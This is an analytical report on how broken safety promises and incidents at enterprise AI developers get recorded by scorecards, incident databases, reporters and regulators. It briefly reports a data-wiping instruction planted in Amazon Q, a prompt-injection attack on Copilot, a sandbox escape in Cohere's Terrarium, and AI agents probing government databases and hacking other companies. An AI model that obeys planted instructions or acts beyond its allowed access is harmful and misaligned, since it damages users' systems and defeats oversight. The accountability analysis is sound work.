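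No such routine exists for broken safety promises. If a former employee knows that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, there is no standard form for reporting it, no agreed deadline and no catalogue of numbered cases. The nearest equivalent is an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous new capabilities. It doesn't cover broken promises, and how the companies use it is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

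### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot rely on an audit log to see which files their staff have opened, including through Copilot. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and passed on its contents without leaving a proper record. A dishonest employee could cause this on purpose, but Korman came across it by accident while testing his own product, so he thinks many customers' logs have gaps.

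A missing log entry can matter a lot, because the log may be the main evidence that someone copied client files before leaving to start a competitor. Hospitals may need the log to show who has looked at medical records, and lawyers use such logs in court.

Korman reported the flaw at once. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes what happened next.

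| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Korman finds the flaw and reports it |
| 7 July | Microsoft says it is trying to reproduce the flaw |
| 10 July | Copilot's behaviour has changed, but Microsoft's status page hasn't |
| 2 August | Microsoft promises a full fix on 17 August and lets Korman publish from the 18th |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him on a call that it has no plans to disclose the flaw |

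Microsoft gave Korman two reasons for not assigning a CVE number. The first was that customers didn't need to do anything, because the fix would reach them automatically. That can't be the whole explanation, because EchoLeak required no action from customers either and got a number. Microsoft then told him it had rated this flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman concedes that this is consistent with Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

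Customers had nothing to install when Microsoft fixed Copilot in August 2025, but they might have had old decisions to revisit. Suppose a hospital had investigated a leak that June, searched the log, found no sign that a suspect had opened the file, and cleared them. After the fix, the hospital still wouldn't know that it should reopen the investigation.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, Microsoft had much longer to fix it than the six weeks between Korman's report and the final repair.

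This is one side's account, and Pistachio sells security products. But Korman gives precise dates and quotes Microsoft's replies. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent site for Microsoft administrators, also describes the gap and the repair.

The case appears on one public list, the AI Incident Database, as entry 1218, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* (2025). The only report attached to the entry is Korman's own article. The database records incidents, so the entry isn't a finding that Microsoft broke a promise.

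### Tampered code in Amazon's programming assistant

In July 2025 a hacker added instructions to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the tampered version on 17 July and learned of the problem six days later, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*.

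The hacker who compromised the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what the hacker called Amazon's "AI security theater", and the resulting story brought the incident to wide attention, according to BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised*. Amazon first publicly acknowledged the incident on 23 July.

Amazon's account changed within two days. In the first version of *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" to change the code and that no users were affected. By 25 July, AWS had confirmed that the malicious code went out to customers but failed to run because of a syntax error. It told customers to stop using the tampered version and gave the flaw a CVE number.

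The first statement was arguably accurate, since nobody seems to have lost any data, but most readers would have concluded that the malicious code never left Amazon. The later version was better because it told customers that they might have a tampered copy and what to do about it. It was also more worrying, because Amazon said that a mistake in the malicious code, rather than any safeguard, had prevented the damage.

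McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, criticised Amazon for being slow. Six days isn't long for a security investigation, but Amazon seems not to have known during that time that there was a problem to investigate. I can't see a specific public safety promise that the tampering broke. Amazon's safety framework covers dangerous capabilities in its models, whereas the outsider had changed the software around a model.

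### Failures in 2026

In June this year, security researchers reported another problem with Microsoft's Copilot, a flaw that exposed business files and login codes, according to Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*. The headline isn't good evidence that criminals had used the flaw, because Okemwa's summary credits the discovery to researchers.

Microsoft has also admitted to a problem that did not require an attacker. Copilot summarised emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders that their employers had labelled confidential, despite policies meant to protect them, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Microsoft says it has fixed this. People Matters does not give the date or name whoever found the problem.

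Microsoft assures customers that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. In the email problem, an extra protection that the customer had switched on failed. That probably didn't contradict Microsoft's assurance, since people can usually open their own sent mail. This is one reason it is hard to say whether a company has broken its word, even when everyone agrees that the product went wrong.

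The assurance about permissions also does not address a larger problem, which is that many companies have old shared folders and public links that give staff access to far more than anyone intended. Copilot is much better than a curious employee at finding what is in them. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reported that security experts take the risk seriously, although the video that prompted the article was fictional. Bargury told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it.

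Bargury's company sells protection against this, so he has a reason to emphasise it. But if he is right, a whole category of failures has hardly any public record. Microsoft can fairly reply that Copilot worked as designed, and the customer is unlikely to announce that its folders were badly managed.

Another flaw in Amazon's assistant for programmers, found by the security company Wiz, let a malicious project run commands on a programmer's computer and potentially steal credentials for cloud services. According to SC Media, Amazon learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a fix on 12 May. The company published its advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), six weeks later, on 23 June.

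SC Media says the commands ran without the user's consent, while Amazon says the programmer first had to tell the software to trust the project. The flaw is less severe in Amazon's version, but probably not by much, because programmers routinely approve such requests.

Amazon also sometimes responds publicly to flaws that researchers have already published. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin issued in October, covers weaknesses in two of Amazon's programming tools and names the blog posts that had described them.

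Cohere's Terrarium is an open-source tool meant to run computer code in a sealed-off environment so that it can't harm the machine underneath. Jeremy Brown, a researcher, used AI to help him find a way for code to break out. Cohere received notice of the flaw on 19 February 2026, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026).

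The flaw in Cohere's Terrarium became public when its CVE record appeared on 14 April, before users had any sign of a fix. BeyondMachines' *Critical Unpatched Sandbox Escape in Cohere AI Terrarium Allows Root Code Execution* advised people to stop using the tool immediately because nobody was maintaining it. By 24 April, the CERT Coordination Center had listed a repaired version, 1.0.1, which Cohere had designated the final release.

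Even then, the official records conflicted, which could have confused customers who checked both. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) lists version 1.0.1 as flawed, while the CERT Coordination Center recommends that version as the fix. The CERT Coordination Center also notes that it received no statement from Cohere.

Terrarium is a side project, and the flaw is almost no evidence of whether Cohere keeps its promises on model safety. One case is also far too few to compare with Microsoft's.

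### Who found the failures

Leaving out the email problem, whose finder is unknown, and Bargury's unnamed cases, there are eight failures to compare.

| Failure | Who found it | How the public learned | Did it break a public safety promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2's missing test, 2024 | Microsoft's own researchers | A press report and the team's apology | Probably not, but it broke an internal rule |
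| Bing tests in India, 2022 (disputed) | Staff at OpenAI | A former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper | Unclear, even if the allegation is true |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Outside researchers | The researchers' report and a CVE record | No specific promise |
| Copilot's audit log, 2025 | An outside researcher | The researcher's article | No specific promise |
| Tampering with Amazon Q, 2025 | The hacker, who told a reporter | A news story and Amazon's bulletin | No specific promise |
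| Copilot data leak, 2026 | Outside researchers | Press coverage | No specific promise |
| Amazon Q flaw, 2026 | Outside researchers | Amazon's bulletin and press coverage | No specific promise |
| Terrarium, 2026 | An outside researcher | A CVE record and a coordinator's note | No specific promise |

Outside researchers found five of the eight failures. The company found one, a reporter revealed one with the hacker's help, and one came to light from inside a business partner. No paying customer revealed any of them. Testers in India complained about the Bing chatbot's behaviour, but they could not have known whether a safety board had approved it.

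These cases aren't a representative sample. Security flaws are easy to find because they are listed in a searchable catalogue, where a search for Cohere soon turns up Terrarium. No catalogue would record it if Cohere had skipped a bias test. So we can't use the table to estimate what share of all failures are security flaws, or to conclude that customers rarely notice problems.

These cases suggest that outsiders and insiders find different kinds of failures. A researcher with a Copilot licence can discover a data leak by observing how the product behaves. But the same researcher could use WizardLM-2 for a month without learning that its developers had forgotten to run a test, which the model might have passed anyway.

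Insiders who know about a skipped test often can't talk. Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticise the company after he left. Even so, his claim about Bing was his only specific complaint in the newspaper story. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed this out and said the agreements might explain why the accusations were so thin.

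Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented Kokotajlo's group, said that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity. Skipping a test that a company had volunteered to run usually isn't illegal, so an employee who reported it might have had little protection.

Neither of the missing-check cases involved a product that businesses were paying for. WizardLM-2 was a free download and Bing is a consumer search engine. Microsoft may be more careful with the products it sells to companies, but we would expect to hear more about problems with these two even if it treated all its products alike, because people keep copies of a free download and members of the public complain on forums.

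The security cases count somewhat against the view that business products are simply safer. Researchers repeatedly found serious holes in these products, and EchoLeak and Terrarium both scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. But this only shows that the products aren't unusually secure. To show that they are worse than consumer products, we'd need to know how many flaws researchers find in each for the same effort.

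### What the security label leaves out

Security advisories are for people who have to fix computers, so they list the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and what to do about it. They generally don't cover whether the company had promised to look for that kind of flaw, or whether it had looked.

Suppose a company publicly promises to have outsiders test every major release for data leaks, then skips the test once. Six months later, a researcher finds a leak. The company responds well, fixing it within three weeks and publishing an accurate advisory with a CVE number, but nobody outside knows that it broke its promise. If five of the company's 20 advisories had this history, the public would still see 20 fixed flaws and no lapses.

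Collections of broken promises, such as ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, would be unlikely to include this kind of failure, because they compare what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. A security advisory describes what went wrong, but not what the company had promised. Of the eight cases above, WizardLM-2 would fit the promise-tracking format most easily, and someone who believed Kokotajlo might add Bing.

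Promising less also keeps a company off such lists. AI Lab Watch's *New page*, which introduced a collection of integrity incidents at leading AI companies, identifies none at xAI apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, and attributes this to xAI never having talked about safety.

Microsoft's successes and failures with prompt injection can appear under different labels. In its summary of its latest Responsible AI Transparency Report, Microsoft lists better defences against prompt injection among its achievements. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*, the company also trained people in these defences. But when someone gets past such defences, as with EchoLeak, the failure appears in a security catalogue. The summary names no individual product failure, so someone who read only the summary would see only the achievements. Microsoft probably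 didn't arrange this to mislead anyone, since different teams write the two kinds of document.

Calling a failure a security flaw is often correct, though. All complex software has security flaws, and no sensible company promises otherwise. A company that ran the tests it said it would run, fixed the flaw promptly and told everyone who needed to know hasn't broken its promises. Judging by what is public, EchoLeak and the 2026 flaw in Amazon's programming assistant both appear to have been handled this way.

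Counting every CVE against a company's safety record would also be a mistake, because companies that voluntarily publish advisories and make it easy to report flaws would look worse than companies that do neither. Making it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities is one of the White House commitments, so a long list of advisories can be a sign that a company is keeping that commitment.

The label fits much less well when a failure doesn't require an attack. Copilot's audit log and its handling of confidential emails could both go wrong during ordinary use. In both cases, customers were relying on a safeguard that didn't work, and they most needed to know which of their past decisions the failure might have affected. Microsoft's procedure for security flaws was based on how dangerous a flaw was and whether customers had to install a fix. Microsoft followed that procedure for the audit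 log and so didn't tell customers about the failure.

The tampering with Amazon Q is a borderline case. It was a security failure because an attacker was involved. But Amazon also released code that nobody there seems to have checked properly, and a company that releases AI models needs a reliable release process for safety too. If Amazon had publicly promised to review every change before release, the tampering would have been both a security flaw and a safety lapse.

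Companies could fix much of this by adding a line to each advisory on whether they had publicly promised to test for that kind of flaw and whether they had done the test. This would give attackers almost nothing useful. Companies would probably resist it, since some of the answers would be embarrassing.

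## Which firms scorecards, incident databases, reporters and regulators examine

A company can also stay off a list of broken promises because the people compiling the list never examined its record. Scorecards are the most systematic outside scrutiny that AI companies get, but each one covers only the companies its producers choose to grade.

### Who gets graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the best-known scorecards, leaves out all three enterprise developers. For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They judged the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

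The institute mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. For this edition it relied on April rankings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

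The institute doesn't consider whether a company sells to consumers, but it does consider location, which makes Cohere less likely to be included. Mistral is the only European company in the index, and it came last. Cohere is Canadian, so it competes for a place with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Cohere were based in Paris, the institute might well have graded it, and it would probably not have done well, since its safety framework scored lowest.

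Other researchers choose companies by what the companies have signed or published, so their samples include enterprise developers. Stelling and colleagues graded every company that had published a safety framework, and METR listed companies on the same basis. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies that had signed those commitments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Its first edition, in 2023, covered Amazon and Cohere but not Microsoft.

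The table compares coverage of the three enterprise developers with coverage of their better-known rivals. The last three rows concern governments.

| | How companies get in | Cohere | Amazon | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Capable models, plus a spread of regions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
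| Stelling and colleagues, and METR's list, 2025 | Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Signing the White House commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US testing agreements, by May 2026 | Agreeing to government tests | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US inquiry into companion chatbots, 2025 | Running a chatbot that people may treat as a friend | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
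| White House accord, September 2026 | Choosing to sign | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI and Google appear in every row. Cohere and Amazon appear in only two, and Microsoft in three.

If a scorecard grades only companies that signed a commitment, a company can avoid it by not signing. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues didn't grade it.

Reporters often learn about safety practices from scorecards, so they can miss what scorecards leave out. The Future of Life Institute's report criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a retreat by "the world's largest AI companies". Microsoft, one of the largest companies of any kind, had weakened its framework five months earlier,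 when it stopped promising to repeat its deeper safety assessments every six months. This was a smaller retreat, since Microsoft kept its promise to pause, but a reporter working from the institute's report would have had no reason to look for it.

Leaving a company out of the index can also hide good behaviour. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has reported on its safety practices to the G7 scheme. Amazon has, but it gets no credit because it isn't in the index. Stelling and colleagues argue that public grades push companies to improve, partly because companies' reputations affect whom they can hire and how regulators treat them. If so, an ungraded company faces less of that pressure.

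There are also few scorecards, and some depend on very few people. According to the institute, Zach Stein-Perlman last updated his AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025 and his other site, AISafetyClaims.org, two weeks earlier, both before Microsoft's in-house models of 2026 and Amazon's Ergo. The scorecards also share evidence. The institute used Stein-Perlman's list of safety research and SaferAI's work on frameworks, though its own panel did all the grading. A company that appears on several scorecards may therefore have had less independent scrutiny than it seems.

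### The White House study

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside experts to attack its models or rewards people who report flaws. They gave a company a point for each question on which they found enough evidence in documents it had released by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

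A company scored zero on any commitment it had no public evidence of keeping. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. A journalist, by contrast, needs evidence that a company did something wrong before reporting a lapse. If enterprise developers say less in public because they reassure customers in private, their scores are likely to be lower.

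The table separates members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, from the other signatories.

| Forum members | Score | Other signatories | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | IBM | 53.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Nvidia | 50.0% |
| Google | 76.7% | Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Palantir | 46.7% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Cohere | 43.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% | Scale AI | 40.0% |
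| | | Adobe | 36.7% |
| | | Inflection | 36.7% |
| | | Stability AI | 36.7% |
| | | Apple | 13.3% |
| **Mean** | **74.4%** | **Mean** | **40.7%** |

The mean for all 16 companies is 53.3%. Palantir's and Scale AI's scores differ from those in the paper's main text, which gives both companies 36.7%. The paper's detailed table of answers gives them 47% and 40%, and only those figures are consistent with the averages that Wang and colleagues report. The text lists Palantir among the companies with no points for protecting model weights, while the detailed table gives it all three points, which accounts for the difference between its two totals. Adobe's 36.7% is correct, at 11 points out of 30. Cohere has 13 points, or 43.3%, though the text prints 43.4%. These discrepancies do not affect Amazon or Microsoft.

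Microsoft and Amazon did well in the study, which is evidence against the idea that companies selling to businesses generally say little in public. Cohere came 11th of 16, slightly above the average for companies outside the Forum.

Scores differ much more by Forum membership than by customer type. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI can be roughly grouped as selling AI mainly to organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and Inflection as better known to the public. This leaves out Adobe and Stability AI, which are hard to place. The business group averages 53% and the public group 59%, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 34 between Forum members and the rest. Without Apple, which lowers the public group's average, the gap would be 16 points, about half the gap for Forum membership.

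Forum membership probably isn't the main cause of the high scores. Belonging to a body that shares information about risks earned companies one point, only 3.3% of the total. The Forum also publishes guidance on safety practices, which may help its members. But the six members are among the richest and most closely watched AI developers, and they can afford staff to write safety documents. All six also signed the White House commitments in the first group, in July 2023. Signing early was not enough for a high score, since Inflection signed then too, never joined the Forum, and scored 36.7%.

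Four of Cohere's 13 points are weak evidence of its safety. They are for marking sound and images made by its AI models, and Wang and colleagues gave them to many companies that make no such models because those companies had nothing to mark. Cohere appears to be one of them. Without these questions, it would have 9 points out of 26, or 35%. Cohere got no points for protecting model weights or rewarding people who report flaws, but it did get one for having outsiders attack its models, a point that neither Amazon nor Microsoft got.

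Cohere and Microsoft published their safety frameworks in February 2025, a few weeks too late to count, so both might score higher now. Amazon and Microsoft differ by two questions out of 30, which is too small a gap to mean much, given that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all answers.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the companies did not all sign the same version of the White House commitments. The July version, which Amazon and Microsoft signed, covered models more powerful than the best in the industry. Cohere signed the September version, which covers models more powerful than the company's own best at the time. A stronger OpenAI model therefore doesn't exempt Cohere from the White House commitments, though it might under the Seoul commitments.

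A company can score high without keeping its promises, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when the company also did things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. A zero could mean either that the company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The study is good evidence of how much companies show the public, but much weaker evidence of lapses.

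### How a failure gets into an incident database

Incident databases have the opposite weakness. They collect failures, but mostly ones that somebody has already written about.

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a report of an AI system causing harm or nearly doing so, usually a news article. Editors check that the case qualifies, group reports about the same event under one number, and record who allegedly built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The gap in Copilot's audit log entered the database this way.

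Harm from a public chatbot is the easiest kind to connect with an AI developer. If a chatbot tells a teenager how to hide an eating disorder, the family can find the conversation on a phone with the company's name on the screen, and a reporter can ask the company for comment. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google from families who say a chatbot encouraged a relative to harm themselves. These cases are serious, and databases are right to record them.

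In the earlier example, a bank's Cohere model left out income from Polish payslips. That case would have to meet several conditions to count against Cohere in a database.

1. Someone outside the bank notices that applicants with Polish payslips get refused more often.
2. They work out that a computer summary caused it, rather than a prejudiced loan officer.
3. A reporter or researcher publishes the story.
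4. The published account names Cohere as well as the bank.
5. Someone submits it to the database.

The fourth step matters most for comparing developers. If the bank won't say whose model it used, the editors can only list the bank. Suppose ten banks had public failures with the same developer's model, and reporters learned the developer's name in two cases. The database would show two incidents for the developer and one for each bank. If a consumer chatbot failed ten times in public, all ten failures would count against the company that built it.

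A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore be misleading even if the editors did their work perfectly. It would also need to account for how much people use each product, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more bad stories than one with a few thousand, even if it is safer.

Sometimes the editors would struggle to assign blame even with full information. The bank chose the task and skipped the checks, while Cohere built a model that couldn't read the payslips properly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable.

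The Future of Life Institute added major safety incidents to its index this year. It warns that its reliance on documented incidents and standard tests "likely understates the true scope of harm". This limitation affects all nine companies in the index, but it would be worse for a company like Cohere, whose customers can run its models where outsiders can't see them.

Reporters, databases and scorecards also depend on one another. A reporter writes about a chatbot's failure, an editor adds the article to a database, experts consider the incident when they grade the company, and another reporter writes about the grade. The failure can thus appear in four places, but a failure at a bank may not appear in any of them if no reporter hears about it.

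### What other industries suggest

The same bias towards familiar companies appears outside AI. Haddock-Fraser and Fraser (2008) found that British companies that sell close to the final consumer tended to report more about their effects on the environment than companies that sell to other businesses. Bartley and Child (2014) found that the American anti-sweatshop movement of the 1990s was more likely to target companies that were powerful in their industry, and also those that campaigners could easily shame.

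Both patterns would help enterprise developers keep a clean record, because outsiders have fewer statements to check when a company reports less, and fewer people check a company that campaigners can't easily shame.

The comparison fits Cohere better than the other two. Most people have never heard of Cohere, so a boycott campaign would achieve little. Amazon and Microsoft are household names, and Amazon has faced many campaigns about its warehouses. But their fame makes them easier to shame over AI only if people know that their model caused the problem, and a customer who gets a bad answer from a telephone company's help desk will blame the telephone company.

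The finding about disclosure fits AI less well. Apple, which sells some of the world's best-known consumer products, scored lowest in the White House study, while IBM scored highest among companies outside the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose a lot, but they also say they expect to build extremely dangerous models, which could explain their long safety documents better than their customer base does.

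Reporters pay some attention to the big enterprise developers. When MIT Technology Review checked on the White House commitments after a year, it contacted the seven original signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, and six replied, according to Wang and colleagues. Cohere, which signed two months after them, was not included. Limiting the check to the original seven was a sensible way to save time, but it meant a smaller company that had made nearly the same promises wasn't asked about them.

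### Government inquiries

American regulators have concentrated on companies with famous chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers from harm by companion chatbots. The seven were Alphabet (which owns Google), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

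This choice is easy to defend because a lonely 14-year-old is much more likely to confide in an app on their phone than in a model that sorts a bank's invoices. Anthropic wasn't on the list either, although the public can use Claude. The FTC therefore seems to have chosen companies by the risk it was studying rather than by how well known they are, so the absence of Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere is some evidence that their products carry less of that risk.

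The FTC's second inquiry, into AI agents, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency disclosed it on 30 September 2026, according to AI Central's newsletter *Incumbent Advantage*. It is examining what the companies disclosed, and how they tried to contain their agents, in a series of incidents that included OpenAI's agents probing government databases. It plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR, which audited several of the incidents.

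This inquiry also followed real failures, so fame alone does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are under investigation. But disclosing failures can draw scrutiny. Both companies had themselves disclosed cases in which their agents hacked other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company that discovered a similar case and kept quiet might have avoided the FTC's questions for much longer.

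### The accord that Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the process.

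Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but that neither man signed it. Bezos no longer runs Amazon, so he may not have been able to sign for it, but this wouldn't explain why Nadella, who runs Microsoft, didn't sign.

The list of signatories partly reflects who was talking to whom that week, so it shouldn't be read as the government's judgement of which companies need watching. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thought of the accord at a state dinner the week before, sent round a draft, and found supporters with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Selling to organisations didn't stop a company from signing, since Nvidia mainly sells chips to businesses and Anthropic has many business customers.

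At first the accord gave outsiders little to check. According to AI Central, it was 308 words long, used "should" throughout, and had no deadlines or penalties. The newsletter argues that the signatories already had most of the accord's controls, and that turning it into law would mainly burden smaller rivals. Cohere could be one of those rivals. The signatories did write that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A law could also cover Microsoft and Amazon.

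The accord became much easier to check in early December. Trump administration officials met the same six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and announced dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere had not joined.

| Deadline | What the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
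| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review whether they are complying |

With these deadlines, reporters can check whether the six companies kept their promises, but the three enterprise developers have no new promises to check. If OpenAI hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, a reporter can write that it broke its promise, while Microsoft made no such promise under the accord.

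Microsoft might still do better than Meta, which had no government testing agreement in May. But government test results may stay secret, whereas anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

### Are observers right to watch the strongest models?

A defender of the scorecards could argue that they should focus on the companies with the most capable models. Those models are the most likely to help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, and the people who study them have little time and money. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, or 333 combinations. Including Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft would add 111 more. If those three companies' models are a year behind, the time may be better used on OpenAI.

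This is a good argument for leaving out Cohere. Cohere doesn't claim in its framework that its models match the best, and the institute says openly that it looks for the most capable models. The argument is also reasonable for Amazon's and Microsoft's own models for most of 2026. To the extent that it is right, the lack of attention supports the lower-risk explanation, because observers are ignoring these companies for a reason connected to safety.

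But the institute's measure of capability can miss dangerous products. Arena ranks systems by which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to whether a system can break into a computer network. Microsoft's MDASH beat Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, but the public can't vote on it because Microsoft restricts access. Someone choosing companies by their hacking tools would have a strong case for including Microsoft.

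The argument also doesn't cover harms that depend little on a model's capability. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, and Cohere rates that harm as likely and severe. A scorecard that chose companies by how many loan and job applications their models process might include very different ones, but nobody publishes the figures needed to produce it.

The best available check is how the three companies do in studies that chose firms by some other rule. On framework scores, Amazon and Microsoft were exactly at the median and Cohere was last. In the White House study, Microsoft came fourth, Amazon tied for fifth and Cohere came 11th. These results don't make any of the three look unusually careful. Amazon and Microsoft look ordinary for companies of their size, and Cohere looks worse than its nearly empty record suggests. Both studies measured documents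 rather than conduct, though, so a cautious company with poor paperwork would get similar scores.

Capabilities also change faster than the lists. Since the institute consulted the April rankings, Microsoft has released two sets of models and Amazon has released Ergo. If either company reaches the top of the rankings and the institute still leaves it out, it will be much harder to believe that observers choose firms by capability alone.

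## Business-focused developers that disclose much or are closely watched

Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft sell to businesses and get much less scrutiny than chatbot makers, so their records alone can't show which factor matters more. Other developers sell to businesses but disclose more or are watched more closely. IBM publishes far more about its AI models than its rivals do. Anthropic has many business customers, but scorecard publishers, reporters and regulators follow it closely. Mistral, a French developer, publishes little but still appears on scorecards.

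### A transparency ranking that business-focused firms lead

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they tell the public. It was the third edition of the Stanford-led index that covered Amazon and Cohere in 2023. The researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model. Of these, 34 concern what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two researchers scored the answers separately and agreed on 89.4% of them.

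The index's average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The American start-up Writer came second with 72, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs came third with 66. All three sell to businesses, and no other company reached 50.

Wan and colleagues count a developer as business-focused if customers' software can call its main model directly and it has no consumer app in Google's app store. Those three companies and Amazon qualify, and they average 68. The seven developers with both an app and a direct connection average 30, and the two that sell only to consumers, Meta and Midjourney, average 23. The rule is crude. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, the answers that Amazon gave the index, anyone can use its Nova models on a public website, and they also help to run the Alexa+ voice assistant. (CRFM is Stanford's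 Center for Research on Foundation Models, which produces the index.)

Business customers give a developer a reason to be open, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM evidently thinks openness helps it win customers. It advertises its top ranking to corporate buyers in *Granite trust, safety and security*, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that the Granite models beat the runner-up by 23 points.

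These results count against the simplest version of the lower-visibility explanation, in which companies that sell to businesses have no reason to say much in public. The ranking has a conflict of interest, since the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that it didn't affect the scores. Google got 41, so a partnership evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

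### What the lead consists of

Most of the lead comes from the 34 questions about what goes into a model. The business-focused firms averaged about five times as many points on these as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Since the average for all 13 was 9.2 points, the business-focused firms must have averaged about 21 and the others about 4. Amazon earned no more than six, so the lead is due to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

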